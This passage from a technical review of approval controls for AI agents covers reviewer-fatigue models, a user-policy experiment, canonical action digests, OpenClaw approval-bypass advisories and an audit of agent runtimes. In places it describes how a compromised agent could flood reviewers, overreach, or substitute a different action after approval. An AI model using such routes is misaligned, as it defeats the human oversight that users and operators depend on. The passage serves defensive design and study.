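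They then simulated an agent that tries to use a grant for a new recipient. Without grants, each attempt went to a simulated reviewer as an ordinary request. The reviewer read the key fields but sometimes overlooked a difference, and let attempts through at a rate of 0.20. With grants, the rate fell to 0.00. The gateway holds the recipient fixed, so the result no longer depends on whether the reviewer spots the change.

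Grants made things worse when the reviewer was careless, approving three requests in ten without reading them and checking the rest correctly. The agent succeeded 30% of the time without grants and 70% with them, because carelessly approving a grant also approves its later uses.

Each of these rates comes from only 20 runs with assumed reviewer errors, so the exact sizes don't mean much. The direction is more believable because a grant repeats the first decision, whether or not the reviewer made it carefully. It would make sense to ask reviewers for more attention before they create a grant than before they approve a single payment, perhaps on a separate page that shows the most the agent could spend.

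### When an agent asks too often

Limits approved in advance reduce the number of requests an honest agent needs to make, but they don't stop a compromised agent from sending so many requests that the reviewer eventually approves a bad one. Agent Step-Up has separate protections against this. It allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute from a session, and locks the agent out after three refusals.

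In simulation, flooding the reviewer with requests always succeeded without these protections, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The protections reduce the number of requests, but the reviewer can make a mistake on any that remain. Most existing software lacks even these protections. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on waiting approvals within a run in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could measure it, and five let an agent raise 20 in a single turn.

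Requesting approval less often is an obvious remedy, so Kodathala and colleagues also varied how much the gateway sent to the reviewer for approval during a session of ten tasks. They assumed that each request made the reviewer more likely to approve the next.

| What the gateway asks about | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 35% |
| Only amounts and new payees | 31% |
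| Nothing | 62% |

The middle policy did only slightly better than the others, and most of its failures came from actions it allowed without requiring approval. The policies ranked differently under other assumptions about fatigue. Standing approvals made no difference because none of the tasks called for a similar action twice, so the test can't show whether they relieve a tired reviewer.

### A model of the tired reviewer

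Turan's paper, from June 2026, works out the consequences of fatigue in more detail. An automatic guard gives each of 125 actions by coding agents a risk score, and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of requests she has had and *C* is her capacity. She catches everything until she reaches her capacity. After that, each request costs her two percentage points, until she catches only one dangerous action in five.

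A high threshold lets dangerous actions past the guard, and a low one tires the reviewer. The best setting therefore lies somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

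The same arithmetic explains flooding. Suppose one dangerous action follows 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests. A guard that sends her 88 percent of the harmless actions gives her 44 requests, 19 over her capacity, so the dangerous action has about a 40 percent chance of getting through. A guard that sends her 26 percent gives her only 13, so she is still within her capacity when the dangerous one arrives. With enough harmless actions, the second guard would also send her too many requests.

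All this comes from simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires, and that nobody fitted the curve to real people. The model also assumes that the reviewer is perfect when fresh and never recovers once tired. The simulation does show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, sending them everything is a mistake. It also gives researchers a curve to measure, but it doesn't show which setting is best for Novak.

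The model also has no standing approvals. An automatic risk score determines which actions the reviewer doesn't see, and it does so badly, which is partly why so many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting. A person who set limits carefully might choose better, but people may not agree on the limits. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87, so what a standing approval allowed would depend a good deal on who wrote it.

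### What 113 people did with their own rules

The best human evidence comes from a preregistered experiment, in which the researcher fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited US residents who didn't work in software, and analysed the results of 113. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions the user hadn't asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

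One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote their own policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

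| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that the policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening model, but that difference wasn't reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

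Yan first assigned participants to conditions at random, which left the policy group small, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. More than half of its 35 members came from this second round and so were not randomly assigned. Yan repeated the analysis on the original random sample, which had 16 people in the policy group, and the policies blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action. The interval was wider, from 9.8 to 40.2. This check makes it unlikely that the late recruits caused the result, but 20.1 points remains the main estimate.

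Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10, so most of the policies settled very little in advance. When the system did ask, people usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 on the spot, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Reading private information is the clearest case. No task required it, so a "never" rule would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking any required action. But participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions in all.

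It isn't clear from Yan's data why the policy group approved requests at such a high rate. The rate leaves out people who had already chosen "never", so those who remained may have been more willing to say yes. But that can't explain the main result, which counts all seven cases of overreach for every participant. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that a request that reached them had already passed some kind of check.

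Overreach isn't always harmful, either, as some of the "failures" in the table are extra services that people wanted. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action said yes, and they may have been glad of the help.

The larger limitation for standing approvals is that Yan's rules had no bounds. Someone who chose "allow" for spending money set no recipient, amount, total or expiry. It is unsurprising that few people chose it, and they might have been more willing to allow $50 for taxis until midnight. The experiment is good evidence against expecting four broad categories to give people better protection. It provides little evidence about the narrow limits in AP2 or Agent Step-Up, which nobody has tested on people in a comparable way.

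Yan's experiment was too short to contradict Turan's model directly. Participants took about 11 minutes and saw at most 18 requests, and in the model a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still review perfectly at that point. Approving every action did best in the experiment, but the model doesn't predict a problem with doing so over that few requests. Neither study shows what real people do after 300 requests.

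The model and Yan's results differ on a smaller point. In the model, reducing the number of requests either makes a reviewer more reliable or has no effect. Yan's participants who saw fewer requests were no better at refusing overreach. The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, because everyone in both saw all seven cases. People with 10 requests approved slightly more of those cases than people with 18. Reducing the number of requests may help a tired reviewer, but these results show no sign that it makes a fresh reviewer more careful.

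It also saved surprisingly little time. Yan had predicted that policies would reduce the total time people spent and produce outcomes that matched their earlier preferences better than the screening model's did. The results supported neither prediction. Writing the rules took time, and one simulated day was too short to clearly make up for it. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, which is plausible because people write the rules only once. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys wouldn't have noticed the weaker protection.

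Yan suggests developing narrower rules from repeated approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient, which she would have to confirm, and keep asking about everyone else. This is close to "allow similar" in Agent Step-Up, and it would produce limits more like the ones Novak set for Brandt Paper. But if the user had been clicking "approve" without reading, the proposed rule would be based on those clicks.

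## When a changed action still counts as the approved one

The four views differ first on how much an action can change before an approval stops covering it. Suppose Novak approves a payment of 250 euros to Brandt Paper and the agent then tries to pay 260. Exact binding blocks the payment. Under use counting, it is a separate action that needs its own confirmation. Under the third view, the request goes back to Novak if the amount was one of the grounds for her decision. A standing approval with a cap of 300 euros allows the payment.

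Under every view, though, the system has to determine whether two requests describe the same action. If its comparison is too loose, a payment other than the approved one goes through. If it is too strict, the system refuses a harmless rewording or treats a repeated request as new.

The consequences of too strict a comparison depend on the view. With exact binding, a system that treats "250" and "250.00" as different amounts only makes Novak look again. With use counting, it may treat a retry as a new payment and ask her to confirm it, and if she does, Brandt Paper could be paid twice. A crude comparison is therefore enough for a designer who only wants exact binding, but counting decisions requires a more accurate one.

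Standing approvals have this problem too. A standing approval can let the amount vary but not the recipient, so the executor still needs a way to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same recipient.

### One way to write each action

The usual remedy is to put every request into canonical form before computing its digest, as Agent Step-Up does. Here are two requests for the same payment, as an agent might word them before and after a timeout:

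| Part of the request | First attempt | Retry | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pay | bank transfer | bank transfer |
| Recipient | Brandt Paper | account ending 8830 | account ending 8830 |
| Amount | 250 | 250.00 | 25,000 cents |
| Currency | left out | eur | EUR |
| Timing | now | left out | immediate |

The two texts have different digests. Before comparing the requests, the system looks up the supplier's account, converts the amount to cents, fills in missing fields and puts the fields in a fixed order. The two requests are then identical, so their digests match.

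Requests can also look identical but differ in effect. Suppose the German and Irish offices each send "pay Brandt Paper 1.250 euros". In German notation the point separates thousands, so the German office means 1,250 euros, while the Irish office means 1.25. Both texts have the same digest, so an approval for the small payment would also cover the large one. The canonical forms are 125,000 cents and 125 cents, but the system can produce them only if it knows how the payment software will interpret each number. The canonical form has to represent what the executor will do with a request, which may differ from what a reader would assume.

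Agent Step-Up handles the routine part of this work with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that fixes the field order, spacing and number format in JSON, the text format of most tool calls. But the standard can't connect a supplier's name with a bank account. Xu and colleagues also say that writing data in a fixed way isn't enough to recognise calls with the same effect, which takes separate rules for each tool. CapLease rejects a call if those rules leave its meaning unclear.

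The rules also need upkeep, because software updates can change how the same information is written. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents from different makers use to pass tasks to each other. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the new version renamed the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The status still means the same thing, but the upgrade would change a digest of the raw message.

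### Numbers, defaults and names

Decimal numbers cause trouble, as they did in Microsoft's approval code, because programming languages differ in whether they write the same number as 250, 250.0 or 2.5e2. The Agent Payments Protocol avoids this problem by storing an amount as a single whole number. Agent Step-Up accepts at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, so nobody has to decide which of several figures an approval covers.

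Defaults are easier to overlook. If a request leaves out the payment date, the bank's software supplies one, perhaps today's. The canonical form should include that date, because an update could later change the default to the next working day while the request stayed the same. Agent Step-Up rejects any argument that the tool's description doesn't list, because the gateway can't determine what the argument does. If a tool has no such description, every call to it goes to the reviewer with a warning.

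The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues has further rules for names and addresses:

- It writes email addresses in lower case and converts domain names in other alphabets to one standard encoding.
- It turns a file location into a full path and follows any links in it, provided the executor runs on the gateway's own machine.
- It stores a computer command as a list of separate arguments, so that nobody has to work out later where one argument ended.
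- It reduces a web address to the type of connection, the server, the port and the path, and rejects addresses that contain a user name or password.

Each rule is a judgment about which differences matter. Mail standards allow "Novak@" and "novak@" to be different mailboxes, but hardly any provider uses them that way, so converting addresses to lower case is a safe simplification. The rule for web addresses is more doubtful because, read literally, it drops everything after a question mark, and on many sites that part identifies the record to change. A designer who copied the rule would need to keep those details elsewhere in the description.

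Tools can have aliases too. Xu and colleagues took 74 tool descriptions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 27 of them for high-risk tools, and presented each tool in several disguises, such as inside a generic wrapper. A check based on the tool's name accepted all 27 wrapped high-risk tools, and so did a check based on the description's wording. A check that used authenticated descriptions rejected all 27 and still accepted the 47 wrapped harmless tools.

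### A test on 648 pairs of calls

Xu and colleagues also measured how well CapLease's rules tell equivalent calls from different ones, using 27 high-risk tools and 648 held-out pairs of calls. The two calls had the same effect in half of the pairs and different effects in the rest.

The system failed to recognise 13.9 percent of the equivalent pairs (about 45) without tool-specific rules, and 0.9 percent (about three) with them. It produced no collisions, in which two calls with different effects get the same canonical form.

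This is encouraging, because the easiest way to miss fewer equivalent calls is to ignore more details, which would tend to cause collisions. The rules avoided this trade-off on these pairs, but 324 pairs are too few to rule out rare collisions. Even if they were a random sample of real calls, finding no collisions would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 percent, which is a lot for a system that makes thousands of payments. And they weren't a random sample, since the researchers who designed the system also put the test together. A company that adds a 28th tool has to write and test new rules for it.

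### How OpenClaw's approvals came to cover more

The arguments of a bank transfer describe nearly everything about it, but the effect of a computer command also depends on the folder it starts in, on environment settings (named values that a program reads when it starts) and on the files it opens. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can run commands on its user's machines, had to add these to its approvals one after another. Its security advisories from March and April 2026 describe the fixes.

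OpenClaw identified an approved command by its displayed text, which trimmed the spaces around each argument, but ran the untrimmed version, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026). Trimming spaces is a form of canonicalization, and it was too loose here because the executor did not ignore the spaces. Release 2026.2.25 tied approvals to the exact arguments.

The approval recorded the working directory as a text path, and the machine worked out which folder the path led to only when it ran the command. Because a path can include links to other folders, the result could change between approval and execution. Release 2026.2.25 therefore rejected working directories that were links, as described in GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026). This didn't cover links higher up in the path, so the next release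 rejected those too if they could change. It also began preparing a fixed plan at check time. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists the plan's fields as the arguments, the folder, the agent and the session.

Some OpenClaw approvals didn't cover environment settings. Release 2026.2.26 added a digest of the settings to a versioned record, and OpenClaw now refuses a command if the record is missing or doesn't match. The developers also removed the older, looser way of matching approvals, avoiding Ethereum's mistake of leaving the new field optional. The defect mattered only in uncommon configurations, and GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026) rates its severity as low.

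OpenClaw's handling of settings needed another fix in April. The code that recorded an approval and the code that ran the command normalised setting names differently, so an approval could omit some Windows-compatible names that still reached the command. Release 2026.4.2 made both follow the same rule, according to the advisory on setting names in GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026).

A command such as "tr" gives only a program's name, and the computer searches a list of folders for a program with that name. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25128* (2026) reports that approvals didn't record which program the search had found. Since release 2026.3.1, approvals have included the program's full path.

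*Script contents.* A script is a file of commands that keeps its name when somebody edits it, so an approval tied only to the name would also cover the edited version. OpenClaw's developers took three attempts to close this gap. On 7 March they tied approvals to the contents of scripts in a few languages. A review the next day found that the fix had missed Bun and Deno, two programs that run scripts, and a second fix on 9 March added them, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026). Other such programs were still missing. Release 2026.3.11 stopped relying on a list of known programs and refused any command that runs a script unless it could tie the approval to exactly one local file, according to the entry on script runners in GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026).

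The same release corrected the approval screen. Until then, reviewers saw a command that the software extracted from the arguments, not the arguments themselves (VulnCheck's *Node-Host Approval UI Mismatch Allows Execution of Unintended Commands* (2026)).

This history suggests that exact binding frees a designer from predicting which details will matter only when a tool's effect depends entirely on its arguments. For a command, somebody still has to think of the folder, the settings, the program and the script, which OpenClaw's developers did over several weeks. IETF's *Evidence Challenge* (2026), a working draft published in August, has the same limit. It defines an "exact action" as one that includes every field the chosen profile treats as consequential, so how exact an approval is depends on which fields somebody listed.

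The last script repair suggests that a system can manage without a complete list by refusing whatever it can't identify exactly. The drawback is that this blocks some everyday programming commands. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent now denies commands that need an approval if they contain inline code, run a project's packaged scripts or could involve several files. The software makes some exceptions, such as looking inside common wrappers to find the one file they will run. For other cases, the documentation recommends an isolated environment or a list of trusted commands, which in practice means approving limits in advance.

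OpenClaw's file check is incomplete even for the commands it accepts. A script may load other files, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the check as "best-effort" and not a full model of everything a program might load. A library that an approved script calls could therefore change without changing the script's digest or invalidating the approval.

### One digest, checked after the claim

OpenClaw's trouble with setting names arose because two pieces of code that should have agreed did not. The developers of an extension that runs AI agents in TYPO3, free software for managing websites, found a related fault. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record dated 9 August, describes their remedy.

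The extension pauses when an agent wants to use a tool that needs approval. Operators could respond on two screens. One sent back a digest of the pending calls, so the software could tell which calls the operator had seen. The other sent no digest, so a response from it could approve calls it had never displayed. The developers moved the digest computation into a single component that both the display and the final check now use, because "two implementations that drift apart silently compare different things".

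The digest covers the pending calls but leaves out the transcript and the counters. Because those change every round, including them would make every approval look outdated.

The timing of the check was wrong as well. Suppose two operators are both looking at a request to edit a page, and both click "approve":

1. The first operator's click claims the run, and the agent edits the page.
2. The agent carries on and pauses again, this time to ask whether it may delete a page.
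3. The second operator's click arrives. The run is waiting for approval again, so this click can claim it too.

If the software had compared digests before step 2, the second click would have passed because the edit was still pending, and it would then have approved the deletion. The extension now claims the run in one indivisible step, reloads its state and compares the digest with the reloaded state. The second operator's digest belongs to the edit, so the software refuses the click and returns the run to the review queue.

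A missing digest counts as a mismatch. The rule also applies to refusals, since refusing the wrong request is a mistake too. If the software can't record who approved a call that changes something, it doesn't make the call.

The developers deliberately made two exceptions. A call that only reads data may go ahead even if the software couldn't store the approval, because the developers didn't want a logging fault to block harmless work. One decision also still covers all the calls in a turn, so an operator who objects to one of four calls has to refuse all four.

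### What ten agent runtimes compare

Many developers get this code from a runtime, a ready-made framework that runs an agent and can pause it for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes in October 2026. They tested nine with a stand-in for the language model, so that the model's answers couldn't affect the results, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

Runtimes were graded on binding by who could change an action between approval and execution. A reviewer's edits to the arguments while approving didn't count against a runtime, because making them is part of the reviewer's job. The grade depended on whether the action could be changed by anyone able to use the documented function for resuming a paused run, or by anyone able to write to the storage where the run waits. A runtime passed if neither could change the action, got a partial mark if only someone with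 storage access could, and failed if someone who could only resume the run could.

Two of the runtimes had two approval mechanisms each, which made twelve rows in all. Of the eight rows where the researchers could measure binding, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

| Approval mechanism | Result | Where the arguments come from when the run resumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | The approved call; it rejects different ones |
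| AutoGen, approval to run code | Pass | The code that the reviewer approved |
| Model Context Protocol, Python version | Pass | The server, which kept them throughout |
| Google ADK | Partial | The session store; it rejects mismatched confirmations |
| LangGraph | Fail | The saved state at that moment |
| Agno | Fail | The saved state at that moment |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | A message history that the caller supplies |
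| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail (low severity) | The call after any later step has edited it |

In the four that failed, an approval means "yes, continue" but doesn't record what the run was about to do. The missing field is the digest of the call, and the runtimes in the first two rows include an equivalent. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) found that displaying the complete canonical action and checking for an exact match when the approval is used blocked the substitutions tested, while legitimate runs still worked.

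The audit also covered the reuse of approvals. In five rows, the only record that an approval had been used was in the run's own saved state, so restoring an earlier copy of that state also restored the approval. These approvals have no nonce or expiry of their own. CrewAI's check and AutoGen's approval for code avoid this problem because they prompt for approval at every call.

Eight rows are a small sample, and a count of three passes doesn't show how many people use each runtime. The researchers judged OpenClaw's binding partial but left it out of the eight because they had only read its code. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, three widely used commercial coding agents. A pass can also mean less than it seems to. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, passed because the arguments never leave the server, but Kodathala and colleagues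 note elsewhere that the user's answer to its approval form isn't tied to any particular action.

The audit tested what a developer gets by following the documentation. A product built on a runtime that failed may still be safe, because its team can add its own digest and nonce and let only a trusted service resume runs.

The results apply to particular releases, such as LangGraph 1.2.15 and Google ADK 2.12.0, so later fixes could change them. The researchers tested several releases of only one runtime, Agno. Versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 would carry out the same approved call twice. Version 3.1.3, the newest they tested, carries it out once unless somebody restores an earlier state. None of the three tied the approval to the call's arguments.

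### A paused task in A2A is not an approval

When one agent works for another, the request for approval has to pass between them. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says the protocol lets agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. A client that has handed over a task therefore can't look up which call the other agent is about to make and has to rely on the messages between them.

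An A2A task can stop in a state called "auth-required". A2A Project's *Life of a Task* classes this as an interruption, unlike "completed" or "rejected", which end the task. A developer who sees a task stopped at the approval step might wrongly assume that the protocol is handling the approval, or that telling the task to continue will supply one.

The state means only that authorization is missing. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that a task stops in this state when a step exceeds the agent's own authority, and that the client must then obtain the authorization. Similarly, under the *Evidence Challenge* draft, using up a single-use request for evidence doesn't show that the evidence was good enough or that anyone authorized the action.

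In AGNTCY's example, a task stops with the message "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." The message comes with the time and identifiers for the task and conversation, but no digest of the restart command or list of its arguments. If a manager replies "approved" and the client passes that on with the task's identifier, the approval identifies the task but not the restart. The agent could apply it to whatever the task does next. To prevent this, the two agents' developers would have to include the command's digest in both the request and the reply, and have the executor compare the two digests before it restarts anything.

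## How long an approval should stay valid

Suppose the developers add a digest, so that the manager's approval covers one exact restart of payments-api. The agent might use that approval within ten seconds, or on Friday evening when the shop is full of customers. Exact binding, use counting and standing approvals mostly rely on a fixed expiry. The fourth view, that an approval lasts only while its grounds hold, requires cancelling the approval when something relevant changes. Shraga and colleagues propose a time limit that the system estimates from current conditions.

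| Method | What the system needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A reliable clock and a suitable period | The facts change before the expiry, or the approval runs out while they still hold |
| Estimated limit | A measurement, its permitted limit and its recent movement | The measurement jumps |
| Cancellation on change | A list of relevant facts and prompt news of any change | The news comes late or never, or the list is incomplete |

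### Fixed expiry

A fixed expiry date ends an approval even if nobody notices that the facts have changed. The largest example is website certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers rely on a certificate long after the issuer checked it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages ending in March 2029. The Forum, whose members issue certificates or make browsers, reasoned that a certificate describes a single moment and becomes less reliable over time. No member voted against the change.

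How long an approval should stay valid depends on how fast the facts behind it change. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates, now offers some that last 160 hours. It requires this short lifetime for certificates that name an IP address, because IP addresses are more transient than domain names (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). By the same reasoning, an approval that depends on today's bank balance should expire sooner than one that depends on a supplier's address.

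Let's Encrypt has no plans to make six-day certificates the default, partly because some of its subscribers haven't automated renewal. Software can renew a certificate, but only a person can renew an approval like Novak's, so every cut in the validity period means more requests for reviewers. Turan's model of the tired reviewer suggests what harm those extra requests might do.

Even an approval with a short expiry needs a final check. In *HGC*, time-limited leases can help coordinate workers, but the system must still recheck the approval immediately before it sends a request.

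The executor's clock may also be wrong. If Novak's approval expires at 10:30 and the clock is five minutes slow, the executor will accept the approval until 10:35. If the clock is five minutes fast, the executor will refuse a valid approval from 10:25. *RFC 9919*, a standard by Ito, Wilson and colleagues for checking whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, describes both errors. It lets software accept an answer slightly after its expiry to allow for clock differences. The tolerance should match the accuracy of the clocks, which may be off by a fraction of a second on a good connection or by as much as a day on a poor one.

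If the clock is slow, a tolerance keeps an approval valid even longer past its intended expiry. With a five-minute tolerance, Novak's approval would then last until 10:40. A one-day tolerance would make a thirty-minute expiry pointless.

### Cancellation and missed events

When someone signs in to Microsoft 365, the sign-in service issues an access token that lets their software read mail and files. The token normally lasts an hour, so an employee dismissed just after signing in could keep access for most of that hour. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made the service less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

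Microsoft's newer method, continuous access evaluation, notifies the mail and file services of events such as a disabled account, a changed password or an administrator's decision to revoke a user's access. The services can then refuse a token before it expires, so Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours.

News of such an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day, so an administrator who needs a new policy to apply at once has to revoke the user's session by hand. A system that cancels approvals may likewise react to some kinds of change much faster than to others.

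A lost message does more damage when tokens last longer. With an ordinary token, the dismissed employee loses access within an hour even if the message is lost. With the longer token she usually loses it within minutes, but she might keep it for more than a day if the message never reaches the mail service. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good, since the case for them depends on what every application supports. Microsoft goes back to one-hour tokens in some cases where it can't enforce a change at once, such as when a company lists more than 5,000 ranges of permitted network addresses. The same arrangement seems good for approvals, with cancellation for speed and an expiry in case the message is lost.

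The CA/Browser Forum instead moved towards shorter certificate lifetimes because it found revocation unreliable. Issuers don't always revoke a bad certificate on time, and a browser's request for its status may time out. The approaches probably differ because Microsoft controls both the sign-in service and the mail service, while the web depends on many independent organisations. An insurer whose executor reads the same log as its claims department is in a position like Microsoft's. If an approval has to be sent to another company's agent, a short expiry is safer.

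Cancellation also requires someone to have decided which changes matter. In the case from Zhang and colleagues, one coding session overwrote another's newer file. Nobody had revoked the approval, so a check for revocation would have found nothing wrong. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues tested on 42 scripted cases would also miss a relevant change that never reached its log.

A designer can choose a different method for each fact. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a system that reuses an old decision must confirm that the reviewer's credentials are still valid. It can obtain a current proof, rely on a statement whose validity period covers the new use, or check for revocation at the time of reuse. The new record includes the source of the proof, the time of the check and any expiry.

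### Keeping the facts from changing

A company controls some of the facts an approval depends on, and can keep them from changing while a reviewer decides. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested this with simulated transfers from team budgets. One transfer in ten waited a second for approval while others competed for the same money. When the system only rechecked the budget after the wait, every pending approval was invalid because another transfer had already spent the money. Reserving the money at the start kept every approval valid.

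The 100 percent loss comes from a test designed to produce conflicts, and a company with ample budgets would see far fewer conflicts. Reservations also slowed other work. With 64 teams, 12.4 percent of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait under reservations, compared with 18 percent under rechecking.

A real reviewer may take a weekend to answer, and a reservation would tie up the money until then, so the reservation needs its own expiry. An insurer also can't reserve a repair estimate and can only find out that it has changed.

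### Counting age from the observation

Any time limit needs a starting point, and the click is tempting because the system records it anyway. But clicking "approve" doesn't make the facts any newer. Research on communication networks has a measure that avoids this mistake. *The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age of a status update as

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*),

where *t* is the current time and *u*(*t*) is the timestamp of the latest update received.

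Suppose Novak's company doesn't want to pay an invoice based on delivery data more than two hours old. The warehouse last updated its records at 8:40, and Novak approves the payment at 10:00. If the two hours run from her approval, the agent can pay until noon, when the data will be three hours and twenty minutes old. If they run from the warehouse's update, the approval expires at 10:40.

An approval usually depends on several facts, each with its own age. If fact *i* was current at time *u*ᵢ and the company accepts it for a period *L*ᵢ, the approval should expire at the earliest value of *u*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ. Bank details confirmed yesterday might be accepted for a month, but this approval would still expire at 10:40 because of the delivery data.

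Under the certificate standard by Ito and colleagues, each answer about a certificate's status gives both the time at which the status was known to be correct and the time the answer was signed. Software judges freshness by the first time and a stated expiry, so signing old information again doesn't make it fresh.

The Forum's ballot will also reduce how long an issuer may reuse its evidence that an applicant controls a domain name, from 398 days to 10. If an issuer uses ten-day-old evidence for a 47-day certificate, browsers will be relying on 57-day-old evidence when the certificate expires. The old limits allowed evidence to reach 796 days old, and limiting only the certificate's lifetime would have left 398 of those days in place.

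### Reviewers who answer late

A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools and passes on its requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait for an approval with no time limit. If Novak approves Friday's request on Monday and the thirty-minute expiry period starts when she clicks, her approval is valid for the full thirty minutes, even though the facts on her screen are three days old.

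*Agent-First Tool API* proposes storing the whole call until somebody approves it. This keeps the arguments from changing during the wait, but the invoice can still change.

The system should therefore check the age of the facts when Novak's answer arrives, and again before it acts. If the facts are too old, it can show her the current ones, mark what has changed and ask her again. Refreshing the facts when she opens the request would be better still, so that she doesn't spend ten minutes on a decision the system will discard. The record then has to show which version was on her screen when she answered.

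Somebody may also stop the agent while an approval request is open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires the harness to withdraw all open requests, reject any later answers and tell the model that nobody denied the requests. Without that message, the agent might mistake the withdrawal for a manager's objection and drop the task.

### Five simulated systems

One crude way to estimate a time limit is from how long something has stayed the same. Web software does this for stored pages, according to the programming blog Public Object (2015). If a page last changed 100 days before the software fetched it, the software treats its copy as fresh for 10 percent of that time, or ten days. Under this rule, a supplier's bank details that had stayed the same for ten years would count as fresh for another year, even if the supplier changed banks tomorrow.

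In *Approved Too Late*, published in August 2026, Shraga and colleagues estimate the limit from how close a measurement is to its boundary and how quickly it has been moving. They tested this on five simulated systems:

- DeltaIoT, a network of wireless devices that changes its communication settings;
- SimTune, which tunes a simulator of cloud computing resources;
- mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs its own components;
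- Switch, which changes between image-recognition models as its workload changes;
- SimDex, which assigns jobs to computers.

In each system, a controller proposes an action and an automated reviewer decides whether it may go ahead. A fixed rule, based mainly on one measurement, determined the correct decision. For DeltaIoT, that measurement was packet loss (the share of messages that fail to arrive), with a limit of 0.10.

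The researchers recorded each system as it ran. They then applied the rule to a proposed action twice, first with the state at check time and then with the state recorded up to ten control steps later. Their main comparison used a delay of eight steps, which is equivalent to a two-second review when the controller acts every quarter of a second.

Holding the action fixed isolates the effect of time, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the controller had waited, because delaying or refusing the action would also have changed the later states.

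After eight steps, the share of proposed actions whose verdict had changed ranged from 5.3 percent in SimDex to 48.4 percent in DeltaIoT. In mRUBiS, the rate roughly doubled, from 16.5 percent after one step to 32.7 percent after eight. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, it was already near 48 percent after one step and hardly changed after that. A shorter expiry would probably help in the mRUBiS marketplace, but in DeltaIoT and SimTune even an approval one step old is doubtful.

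### What the percentages measure

*Approved Too Late* reports three rates that are easy to confuse because each counts a different group of actions.

| Measure | Actions counted | Result at eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | All proposed actions | 5.3 to 48.4% |
| Approval expiry | Actions that went through and were acceptable at check time | 3.4 to 24.7% without a freshness check, 0 to 1.8% with one |
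| Invalidity at use | All actions that a language model approved | 11.5 to 36.8%, in DeltaIoT |

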